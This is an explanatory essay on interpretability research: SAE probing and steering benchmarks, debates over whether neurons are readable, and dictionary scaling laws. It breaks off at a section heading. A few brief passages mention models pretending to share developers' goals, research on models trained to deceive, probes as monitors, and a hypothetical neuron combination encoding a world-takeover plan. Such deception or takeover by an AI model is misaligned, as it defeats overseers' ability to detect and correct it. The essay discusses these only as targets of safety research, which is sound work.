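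A probe can also learn patterns that merely correlate with its labels. If every living-room sentence in the training data had ended with a question mark, the probe would have learned to detect question marks too. A meaningful latent should do better in that situation. Smith and colleagues used SAEs to find several such patterns and removed them from their data before the comparison, which they acknowledge slightly biased the results against the SAEs.

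### 113 classification tasks

Detecting harmful intent might be a task that suits probes. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. To create conditions in which a few meaningful latents should help most, they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, flipped up to half the labels, or changed the language or style of the test sentences. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

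The study tested whether practitioners would benefit from adding SAE probes to their existing methods. For each dataset, the researchers used validation data to choose the best of five standard methods and scored it on separate test data, then repeated the procedure with SAE probes included. With plenty of clean data, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, adding SAE probes made no meaningful difference on average. Validation data is unreliable when labels are noisy or the test data shifts, so in those cases the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear probe. The SAE probe did no better with noisy labels and worse on shifted data.

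An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, but on only one dataset. It used each latent's highest value in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had looked only at the last token. When they tried the Anthropic approach on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes won 19.6 percent of the time, up from 2.2 percent. But when they also gave the competing probes a better way to combine information across tokens, the figure dropped to 8.7 percent. In a companion post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that throughout the project, promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline. This discouraged them because they "really wanted SAEs to win".

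Among eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, the newer ones tended to perform slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant.

The DeepMind test and this study are not fully independent, because Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. Even so, results from 113 datasets are much harder to dismiss than results from one, and both teams had expected SAEs to help.

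### Steering

Much of the excitement about SAEs came from using them to control models rather than to classify text. The Claude 3 Sonnet study tested a simpler steering method with only one or two examples of each kind. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) gave the same sort of method 72 examples of each kind and found that it beat SAEs.

They tested two layers each of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat models, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to match it. In the detection test, each method had to recognise text that contained the concept, and some of the negative examples used a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while each method pushed it towards the concept. A language model rated each answer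 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score combined the three ratings a, b and c as

$$\frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c}$$

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 therefore scores 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. A model that talks only about the Golden Gate Bridge scores badly if it ignores the question. The main methods had these average scores:

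| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Most of the SAEs' trouble with detection came from poor descriptions of their latents. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the latent instead, the SAEs' detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, barely above the 0.914 of a classifier that only counts the words in the text. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than SAEs, so a direction that detects a concept well may still steer the model poorly.

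The average steering score for prompting rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the score for SAE latents stayed at about 0.17. SAEs therefore fell further behind prompting on the larger model, although two model sizes are too few to show whether this pattern extends to frontier models.

Wu and colleagues wondered whether better descriptions would help, and Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) investigated this in *Steering LLMs?*. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as baseball. For each tag, they looked for latents that were active in posts with the tag and mostly inactive in others. They dropped latents with little effect on the model's output and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though less well than prompting.

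This is only a partial rebuttal. The LoRA score comes from *AxBench*, which used different concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen tested their best matches instead of a random sample. They also say that *AxBench* used one steering strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept, so it is unclear how much this contributed. Still, Jørgensen and Hansen's latents were nearly as good as prompting at getting the concept into the answer, so *AxBench* probably did underrate what SAEs can do.

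However, the improvement relied on posts that people had already tagged. An SAE loses part of its advantage over a probe if it needs labelled data before anyone knows what its latents mean. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call steering with latents "controlled damage" to the model and think it is more useful for research than for products.

### Whether larger dictionaries help

Larger dictionaries do not consistently make SAEs more useful in *SAEBench* (2025), although optimists hope they will fix many of these shortcomings. The benchmark compares SAEs on tasks such as probing, removing knowledge from a model and removing the influence of a misleading correlation. According to the summary of its results in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026), larger SAEs rebuild activations better, but their performance on practical tasks often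 levels off or gets worse. When labelled data is available, probes and small networks trained on the raw activations often match or beat SAE latents. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise found that dictionary size mattered relatively little for their probes.

Feature absorption is one reason a larger dictionary can be worse. Suppose a small dictionary has a latent for numbers that also fires on dates. A larger dictionary has room for a separate date latent. If the direction of that latent also includes what dates share with other numbers, it can reconstruct a date without the number latent. Training rewards having fewer active latents, so the number latent stops firing on dates. It is still described as a latent for numbers, and anyone who relies on that description will miss every date.

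Matryoshka SAEs reduce this problem. They train several nested dictionaries at once, and each has to reconstruct the activation without the latents found only in larger ones. The smallest dictionary therefore has to cover dates without relying on a more specialised latent. In the *SAEBench* tests on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, these SAEs had much less absorption, and their performance on several practical tasks held steady or improved as the dictionaries grew.

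So the harm from larger dictionaries is at least partly fixable. But the Sonnet study's smooth scaling curves predict an SAE's training loss, which can improve while the SAE becomes less useful.

### Finding what nobody thought to label

A linear probe can only find a concept that someone has already thought of and labelled. SAEs need no labels, which is why many of their defenders think the benchmarks test them on the wrong task.

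Sam Marks, who has used SAEs to remove unwanted influences from classifiers, made a version of this objection in a public exchange about the DeepMind results. He argued that even if SAEs decomposed activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a classifier built on a few latents might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. He thought the experiments tested whether classifiers do better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is not specifically a claim about SAEs. Another commenter suggested that an SAE might find the model's own concept of harm, which could differ slightly from the benchmark's. The latent would then do badly on the benchmark but could better predict when the model will refuse.

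Nanda replied that harmful intent matters in practice, so a method that fails to capture it is less useful, whatever the reason. He would have been satisfied if SAEs had come close to the probes, but the size of the gap suggested to him that they had not found the right concepts. Smith and colleagues concede part of Marks's point, writing that they are now much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. The probing results are therefore good evidence against using current SAEs as classifiers, but weaker evidence about how well they decompose a model's activations.

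The evidence on discovery is thinner and consists mostly of individual cases. Smith and colleagues found that one of the latents that best separated their harmful and harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. They then discovered that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They are not sure they would have noticed this with linear probes alone unless they had read through the data.

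Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a dataset of human and AI-written text. A latent that fires mostly on punctuation scored 0.82 at telling the two apart, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. But when they ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation. In another dataset, which labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, both a latent and a probe helped reveal that many of the labels were wrong. The latent did considerably better than the probe on the mislabelled sentences, even though the researchers had used the faulty labels to choose it.

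These cases support a limited advantage for SAEs. A probe gives one direction that may mix several causes, while an SAE gives a list of separate candidates, often with descriptions. Someone who doesn't know what is wrong with a dataset may find the list more useful, even if a probe could have led to the same answer.

An SAE's discoveries are still only hypotheses. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) searched for latents that predict when the 1- and 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models will answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. They found many, but a large share seemed to track the format of the prompt, the topic or the order of the answers. After screening these out, they changed the remaining latents one at a time. This shifted the models' preferences more than changing random latents did, but it rarely turned a wrong answer into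 a right one. The direction of the shift also varied when they reworded the prompt or reordered the answers.

Marks thinks that discovering unexpected problems accounts for only about 35 percent of the value of interpretability. He puts more weight on cases where people know what they are looking for but cannot collect data that isolates it. For example, a model's answers might reflect its own beliefs or what it expects the user to believe. If the two always match in the available data, labels cannot separate them, but a person reading the latents might. He and his colleagues removed the influence of gender from a classifier without using gender labels. He acknowledges that the result became less impressive when deleting gendered words later proved effective on the same task. Another participant doubted that such cases would arise often if developers put as much effort into creating suitable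 data as into interpretability.

### DeepMind's pragmatic view

The DeepMind team changed course for several reasons. They called their own result disheartening but insufficient by itself, and Nanda said his view rested on the combined evidence. Other groups had tried SAEs for probing, steering and removing knowledge, with poor results. SAEs also had known defects, including absorption and missing features. The few successes against proper baselines mostly involved simple or contrived tasks, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions in code. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat the baselines.

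The decision reflects a view about what interpretability should aim for. Ambitious researchers hope to recover the true concepts inside a model. Smith and colleagues doubt that current SAEs come close to this, and they are not sure that such concepts exist. The pragmatic alternative is to accept imperfect understanding as long as it helps with a real problem, such as debugging a strange failure or noticing that a model is only pretending to share its developers' goals. Researchers then test a method on a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability, and compare it with other ways of doing that task.

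On this view, SAEs remain one tool among several. The team still recommends them for exploring unexplained behaviour, and suggests that making acceptable SAEs with less compute may be more useful than improving their reconstructions. It also thinks that developers could already use linear probes, which take little compute, to monitor frontier models. The team shifted its own plans towards comparing models, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length.

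The pragmatic view judges SAEs on today's tasks, which may be a poor guide to future ones. Prompting and probes are strong competitors when people know what they want and can check the result, but SAEs might matter most when neither is true. Smith and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one, or to know how much one success or failure on a practical task should count. Still, the pragmatic view sensibly places the burden of proof on SAEs, because a method that is expensive to train should have to show some advantage over one that costs very little.

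### From 9 billion parameters to a frontier model

These negative results come from models with at most 9 billion parameters, not from closed frontier models, so they do not show that SAEs would lose on a frontier model.

A larger model might represent concepts more cleanly, which would help an SAE but would probably help a probe too. The probe was already almost perfect at detecting harmful intent, so a better SAE could at most match it. SAEs have more room to outperform probes on subtler tasks or on tasks without labels.

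Optimists also lack the corresponding evidence. The Sonnet study did not compare its latents with a trained probe or a well-written prompt. A developer could get this evidence by running the DeepMind and *AxBench* comparisons on its own leading model. Outsiders could do the same on an open model the size of Kimi K2 Thinking if they had a good SAE for it.

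## The case that large models can be read without a dictionary

On 15 October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can already understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Researchers train dictionaries because they believe a model's own neurons are too tangled to study one at a time, and optimists and sceptics about SAEs mostly agree on this. Cammarata thinks the field came to believe it by studying networks with design flaws and using weak tools. If he is right, small models misled researchers by making large models look harder to read than they are.

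Cammarata helped create the view he now rejects. He co-wrote *Zoom In* (2020), which introduced superposition with an example from an image model, and he later started OpenAI's project to label neurons automatically. He calls the new essay a working hypothesis.

### The original evidence for superposition

A neuron can respond to several things for two opposite reasons. It may generalise, grouping things because they are alike, or the network may be in superposition, packing unlike things into one neuron because they rarely occur at the same time. Under superposition, the network could have combined its features in many almost equally good ways, so a researcher who knows one thing a neuron responds to can infer almost nothing about the rest. The researcher would first have to separate the features, for example with an SAE. If neurons only generalise, the researcher can study them directly.

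Much of the early evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. Researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories. For example, a small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. A shortage of neurons should instead have made the smallest versions mix the most unrelated things.

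This is good evidence that limited capacity did not make InceptionV1 hard to interpret, because size and data stayed fixed while the architecture changed. It is weaker evidence about language models. InceptionV1 sorts images into about a thousand classes, while a language model has to store a vast number of rare facts. In the toy networks of 2022, rare features were the ones that went into superposition. The result also depends on Cammarata's own judgment of what counted as easy to interpret.

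Cammarata has also reinterpreted the example in *Zoom In*. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit (a group of connected neurons) in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, so there is no reason to call it storage. He knows of no other published circuit with this structure.

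The most famous polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with a car seen at an angle. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, the neuron also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

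With enough ingenuity, people can find a common thread in almost any list. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball imagines a neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, then reveals that Italy produces all of them. Several other countries do too, so a researcher who settled on "Italian products" might be wrong. A description is credible when it correctly predicts how the neuron will respond to new examples. The V shape seems to predict the neuron's response to flames and bullet trains, although the revision suggests that it explains why cats and cars share a neuron better than it describes everything the neuron does.

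### Neurons that branch

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mess to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy" and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

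Poor tools can also make a neuron's behavior look more arbitrary than it is. An automated tool assigned unrelated functions to a neuron for the *Titanic*, but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the text before each token. In another case, which Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes from the essay, a neuron in a frontier language model fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr".

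These examples suggest that researchers have often given up on neurons too early, but they do not show that every shared neuron has a unifying idea behind it. A third possible explanation, besides relatedness and superposition, is that sharing a neuron lowers the loss. Bricken and colleagues' calculation with four features showed that training can favour a neuron with two meanings for this reason, even if the meanings are unrelated and nothing is in superposition. Neurons could therefore still be hard to read even if superposition were refuted.

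Cammarata expects the problem to shrink as models grow. A small model has few neurons, so each has to cover a lot, whereas a larger model can give each branch its own neuron. One example in the essay is a neuron for feeling righteous when a bargain purchase turns out better than an expensive one. A neuron this narrow is easy to recognise once someone thinks of the right description. Anthropic's rater had no hypothesis for most of the 512 neurons in its one-layer model, but if all large models work the way Cammarata describes, that result was a poor guide to them.

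### The audit of Qwen3-32B

For language models, Cammarata relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. A neuron's activation in models like Qwen3 can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign separately, as a "pole", instead of counting whole neurons. He estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the other 2 to 4 percent.

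Counting poles rather than whole neurons makes the result look somewhat better. A neuron that means one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles, although many people would call it polysemantic. If 90 percent of poles had one main role, and the two poles of each neuron were independent, about 81 percent of neurons would have one main role on each side.

Cammarata warns against taking the percentages too seriously. They depend on how deep in the network he looks, how he treats weak activations, and what he counts as one thing (whether similar idioms in two languages are one meaning or two, say). How he treats weak activations matters most. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and the *Titanic* neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When Cammarata looked closely at strong activations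 only, about 97 percent of a few small samples were not arbitrary mixtures. He says he included an overall number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one.

Concentrating on strong activations is risky because the 2023 rater expected to catch neurons that only seem to have a single meaning by looking at weaker ones. There is a precedent for this worry in SoLU, an activation function designed to make neurons more readable. It worked for many neurons, but its designers suspected that many other features the model needed were still not aligned with neurons, and had a large effect only when the readable neurons were silent.

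*NeuronScope* (2026) shows how much the definition matters. It describes an automated system for explaining neurons that breaks each explanation into single conditions and groups the similar ones. In one early layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, a basic version of the system found about five groups of meaning per neuron. One neuron, for instance, might have a group for causation and another for uses of prepositions. Cammarata might describe the same neuron as having one main function and a few offshoots. Both counts can be right, so neither settles how readable the neurons are.

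A prediction test avoids some of this trouble. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports one on which ordinary neurons did badly. GPT-4o mini described each of 100 random neurons from the text that activated it most, then used the description to sort 20 new examples into ten on which the neuron fired and ten on which it did not. Guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.866 for a transformer constrained to use only a few neurons at a time. This was 43 percent better than an ordinary transformer with the same loss, which must therefore have scored about 0.61. A weak tool can't fully explain that low score, because the same tool did well on the sparse model. However, the models compared were built as a testbed, and their neurons may be less readable than those of Qwen3-32B.

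### How much of the improvement comes from scale

Cammarata has also returned to GPT-2 XL, the model whose neurons his OpenAI project labelled in 2023. Even by its most generous measure, the project could interpret only about 1.7 percent of the model's 307,200 neurons. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, Hindustan Times reported. The margin of error from sampling is about four percentage points either way.

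GPT-2 XL has not changed since 2023, so the whole rise from 1.7 to 70 percent comes from better tools and a different standard for what counts. Only the rise from 70 percent to 90 percent in Qwen3-32B could reflect cleaner neurons in larger or newer models, and it compares a figure for neurons with a figure for poles. thezvi likewise warns that the 1.7 and 90 percent figures are not directly comparable. The audits therefore give much stronger support to Cammarata's claim that researchers underrated neurons than to his claim that neurons improve with scale.

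### Pruning the weak neurons

In November 2026, Curt Tigges, also of Goodfire, and his co-authors released *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay. They tested whether a model needs most of its neurons for any given token. In each layer, they kept the neurons with the strongest activations on each token, set the others to zero, and measured how much worse the model predicted text.

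They tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, a router picks feed-forward blocks, called experts, for each token, and the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. Keeping the strongest 320 of these neurons, about 7.8 percent, raised the loss by only 2.9 percent.

That is impressive, but it is evidence of sparsity, not readability. A neuron that fires for either of two unrelated things can still be silent most of the time. Superposition works only if features are rarely active together, so both sides of the dispute should expect sparse activity. The 2.9 percent is also hard to judge on its own, since GPT-4 lost a lot of ability with an SAE that looked nearly perfect by another loss-based measure.

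The labelling results, summarised in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), bear more directly on readability. Tigges and his co-authors grouped the contexts in which a neuron fires by the reason it fires, and found that most neurons had only one group. Their automatically generated written explanations also predicted how the neurons behaved.

testingthewaters praises the work but argues that the choice of test text could decide the result. An explanation that works on familiar documents may fail in the unusual situations that matter for safety. The post suggests trying patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, nonsense text, odd tokens that make models misbehave, system prompts and jailbreaks. It also proposes a simple standard, that an explanation of a model's behaviour should be more informative than reading the prompt. The DeepMind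 team's experience with harmful requests makes this a reasonable demand, because their SAE classifiers did well on familiar data and fell behind only on unfamiliar data.

Cammarata says he found results similar to those for Qwen3-32B in models as large as Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters. But the companion's sparsity figures all come from one 35-billion-parameter model, so they cannot show how the number of neurons needed changes with model size.

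### What happens as models grow

The group inneratom-ai tested this on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (28 November 2026). It measured how many neurons each model needed per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent.

In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. This is what one would expect if neurons become narrower, since a narrower neuron has something to do on fewer tokens. The number of neurons needed nevertheless rose in every family:

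| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Both results follow from how fast the models grow. The smallest Gemma 3 model has about 14,000 / 0.379 ≈ 37,000 neurons in all, and the largest has about 286,000 / 0.215 ≈ 1.33 million, or 36 times as many. The share that the model needs fell to 21.5 / 37.9 ≈ 0.57 of its earlier value. Multiplying the two gives

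$$36 \times 0.57 \approx 20.5$$

For the number to stay at 14,000, the share would have had to fall 36-fold, to about 1 percent.

The falling share supports Cammarata's picture of specialised neurons. The rising number counts against his hope that large models are easier to understand, because a full account of one prediction has to cover more parts. In the largest Gemma 3 model, it would cover thousands of neurons in each layer, compared with fewer than 300 active latents at the one layer that Templeton and colleagues studied in Claude 3 Sonnet. This comparison makes the SAE look better than it is, because the SAE left up to 35 percent of the variance unexplained. Even so, it is not clear that replacing a dictionary with neurons gives people less to read.

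These counts are probably higher than necessary, because the strongest activations are not always the most important. A neuron's effect also depends on how later layers use it, so a better selection rule could keep fewer neurons. The choice of rule already makes a difference in the model that Goodfire tested. Tigges and his co-authors had left one expert, which processes every token, out of the count. Including it raised the share of active neurons kept under the original rule from 7.8 percent to about 18 percent. Ranking all the neurons together instead of layer by layer reduced that share to 12 percent.

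inneratom-ai also found that the router can make neurons look cleaner than they are. The group called a neuron selective if its strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens. Expert neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. To see why this might happen, suppose a router sends one expert nothing but numbers and dates. Any neuron in that expert will then seem to specialise in them, whatever it would do with other text. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping similar items, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent cleanness in those models came from the sorting.

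The group has not repeated this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the result may not hold there because that model's choice of expert depends much less on the token being processed. Routing is also part of how the model works, so a neuron that is clean only on the tokens it receives may still be useful to study, as long as someone can also explain the routing. The group plans a labelling study to test the 90 percent figure. So far, it has studied how many neurons matter but not what they mean, and its models are much smaller than Kimi K3.

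### Circuits made of neurons

Preserving all of a model's predictions takes far more neurons than explaining one behaviour. In November 2025, a year before the companion paper, Arora, Wu and colleagues at the interpretability organisation Transluce looked for the neurons responsible for particular behaviours. They reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of MLP neurons are as sparse as those made of SAE latents. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are", roughly 100 neurons were enough.

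This matters because researchers had usually assumed that a circuit made of neurons would be too large to study, and had trained SAEs partly to get smaller ones. If neurons do equally well, researchers can skip training a dictionary and avoid its reconstruction error, because neurons are already part of the model. Arora and Wu also led the *AxBench* study, where methods that need less compute were also competitive with SAEs. Still, a circuit can be small without being readable, and subject-verb agreement is much simpler than the multi-step reasoning that researchers most want to understand in frontier models.

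### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

Cammarata thinks it matters little where one draws this line. If a neuron has two or three meanings, he would still count it as a single unit whose meanings belong together, and he thinks the important question is why the network grouped them. Hyperdimensional quotes him as saying that he used to think of neurons as nouns, such as "car" or "curve", and now thinks of them more as gates that let some information through and keep other information out. On this view, whether a neuron has exactly one meaning is almost the wrong question.

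That answer is fair if the aim is to understand how a network developed, but it helps less if someone wants to use a neuron as a detector. A monitor built on the *Titanic* neuron would also raise weak alarms for steam engines, and a developer would need to know about such offshoots before relying on it. Nanda's complaint therefore matters in practice even if every offshoot is related to the neuron's main function.

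Nanda also worries that people may understand part of what each neuron does with no guarantee that the picture is complete. Hindustan Times illustrates this with a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A list of labels for single neurons would not reveal this. People could not simply check the combinations either, because the 1.33 million neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model form nearly 900 billion pairs.

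Cammarata expects each part of a network that people understand to make other parts easier to understand, just as each answer in a crossword narrows down the ones that cross it. He argues that mapping the whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about. He thinks a word like "deception" is a useful starting point, but that the behaviour probably has a finer structure that people will have to look for. AI agents could do much of the work. However, he calls the idea that this approach might be most of what interpretability needs highly speculative. So far he has mainly presented well-understood neurons, and the crossword argument will be more convincing once labels for some neurons have helped to predict what others do, including in combination.

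The wider field has not abandoned the older view. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still describes individual neurons as often polysemantic and treats this as a reason to study the activation space as a whole.

### Where superposition may remain

Cammarata's method can work even if his claim that networks learn by one principle, generalisation, is not true everywhere. Superposition might be absent from the neurons and present elsewhere. Linda Linsefors (2026) argues for roughly this division in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She believes that a typical well-trained transformer compresses its features in the residual stream, using directions that are almost at right angles, but not in its MLP neurons.

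One of her reasons is that if a model used superposition in its neurons as well as its residual stream, she thinks interference between overlapping features would create too much noise, and the effort of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. The residual stream also needs compression much more than the neurons do, because in a large model over a million neurons may add their outputs to the same few thousand numbers. Finally, she points to VPD, a method that divides a model's parameters into parts. It found fewer working parts in the MLP layers than there were neurons, whereas superposition should produce more parts than neurons.

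*Complete or Sparse* (2026) also gives a mathematical argument for readable neurons. It proves that if activations cannot be negative and the network must limit its energy use, the best possible code gives each neuron a single meaning. The first assumption does not fit models like Qwen3-32B, whose neurons have both negative and positive poles. The proof also does not guarantee that training finds the best code. The paper offers its theory as an explanation of why SAEs succeed, so its conclusions are compatible with using either neurons or dictionaries.

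If Linsefors is right, the value of a dictionary depends on where researchers train it. An SAE trained on MLP neurons, like the one in Anthropic's 2023 study, would mostly be a compute-heavy substitute for studying the neurons directly. The residual stream has no equivalent of neurons, and the individual numbers in its activation vector need not mean anything. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and Goodfire's for Kimi K2 Thinking both come from the residual stream, so Cammarata's evidence about neurons does not make them redundant.

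## How much of a large model's activity a dictionary leaves out

An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly. Optimists think the missing part consists mostly of rare features, so they expect it to shrink as dictionaries grow. Sceptics suspect that some of it will remain at any dictionary size, and that more will be missing in larger models. The most detailed measurements on a large model come from OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4, and they partly support both views.

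### Sixteen million latents on GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 small and on a series of increasingly large models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup, ending with GPT-4 itself. For the GPT-4 series, they trained on the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model, where they expected many features not yet specialised for predicting the next token. The TopK design let them change the dictionary's size while holding the number of active latents, k, fixed.

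A large dictionary helps only if its latents stay in use. In tests without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of latents died during training. To prevent this, the team initialized each latent's encoder weights to its decoder direction and added a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed. The largest SAE had 16 million latents, about 15 million of which were still alive after training on 40 billion tokens.

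Larger dictionaries generally did better on other tests too. On GPT-2 small, for instance, the team used 61 labelled datasets to check whether the dictionary had latents for known concepts, and scores generally rose with the number of latents. But they reported that a large fraction of the text that activated random latents, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning. They thought better techniques and larger dictionaries might fix this.

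### The scaling law, term by term

For SAEs that had trained until their error stopped falling, Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to the results on GPT-4:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\,\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \,\ln n} + e^{\,\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

L is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average activation. n is the number of latents, and k is the number active on each token. The fitted constants are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085.

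The first exponential is the error that more latents can remove. β_n and γ determine how fast it falls as n grows, and because γ is negative, extra latents help more when more of them can be active at once. The second exponential does not contain n, so adding latents cannot reduce it. It falls slightly as k rises, because η is negative.

With k set to 128, the formula becomes roughly

$$L(n, 128) \approx 2.14\,n^{-0.221} + 0.177$$

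which gives these errors for three dictionary sizes:

| Latents | Error that more latents can remove | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10.1% | 17.7% | 27.8% |
| 16 million | 5.5% | 17.7% | 23.2% |
| 1 billion | 2.2% | 17.7% | 19.9% |

Halving the removable part of the error takes about 23 times as many latents. Going from 16 million latents to a billion would lower the total error by only about three percentage points, although that estimate extrapolates far past any dictionary the team trained. The number of training tokens needed grew roughly as n to the power 0.65, where n is the number of latents, so 62.5 times as many latents would need about 15 times as many tokens. Compute grows with the product of latents and tokens, so the larger SAE would take about 900 times as much compute to train.

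The researchers had not been sure that the error should have a floor, but including one made the formula fit much better. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure besides sparse features. In the extreme case, some of the activation could be unstructured noise, which a dictionary can hardly compress. A fit over a limited range can't prove that the floor is real, because an error that falls very slowly looks much like one that has stopped falling. The difference may not matter much for any dictionary that is practical to train.

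Allowing more active latents lowers the floor, from 19.9 percent at k = 32 to 17.7 percent at k = 128. But as k approaches the activation's number of dimensions, reconstruction becomes trivial and the latents no longer have to correspond to anything in particular.

### Larger models leave more unexplained

Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 series needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. With k fixed at 32, the larger models' error also fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. Enlarging the dictionary in proportion to the model might therefore not be enough to keep that error from rising.

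A newer study of open models found a similar result. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained SAEs with about 32,000 latents near the middle of three Qwen3 models. With the same number of training tokens, the SAE explained 79.6 percent of the variance in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 74.3 percent in the 8-billion-parameter one. The unexplained share was about a quarter larger in the 8-billion-parameter model.

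Holding k fixed may exaggerate the effect. A more capable model could represent more things at once, so an SAE limited to 32 active latents would have to leave more of them out. Raising k could help, but each activation would then take more work to read, so the larger model would still be harder to interpret.

A larger dictionary can therefore leave out less of a given model's activity, even if the part left out grows with each new generation of models. Whether it does grow depends on how much more compute developers are willing to use for training dictionaries.

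### Why a small error can cost so much

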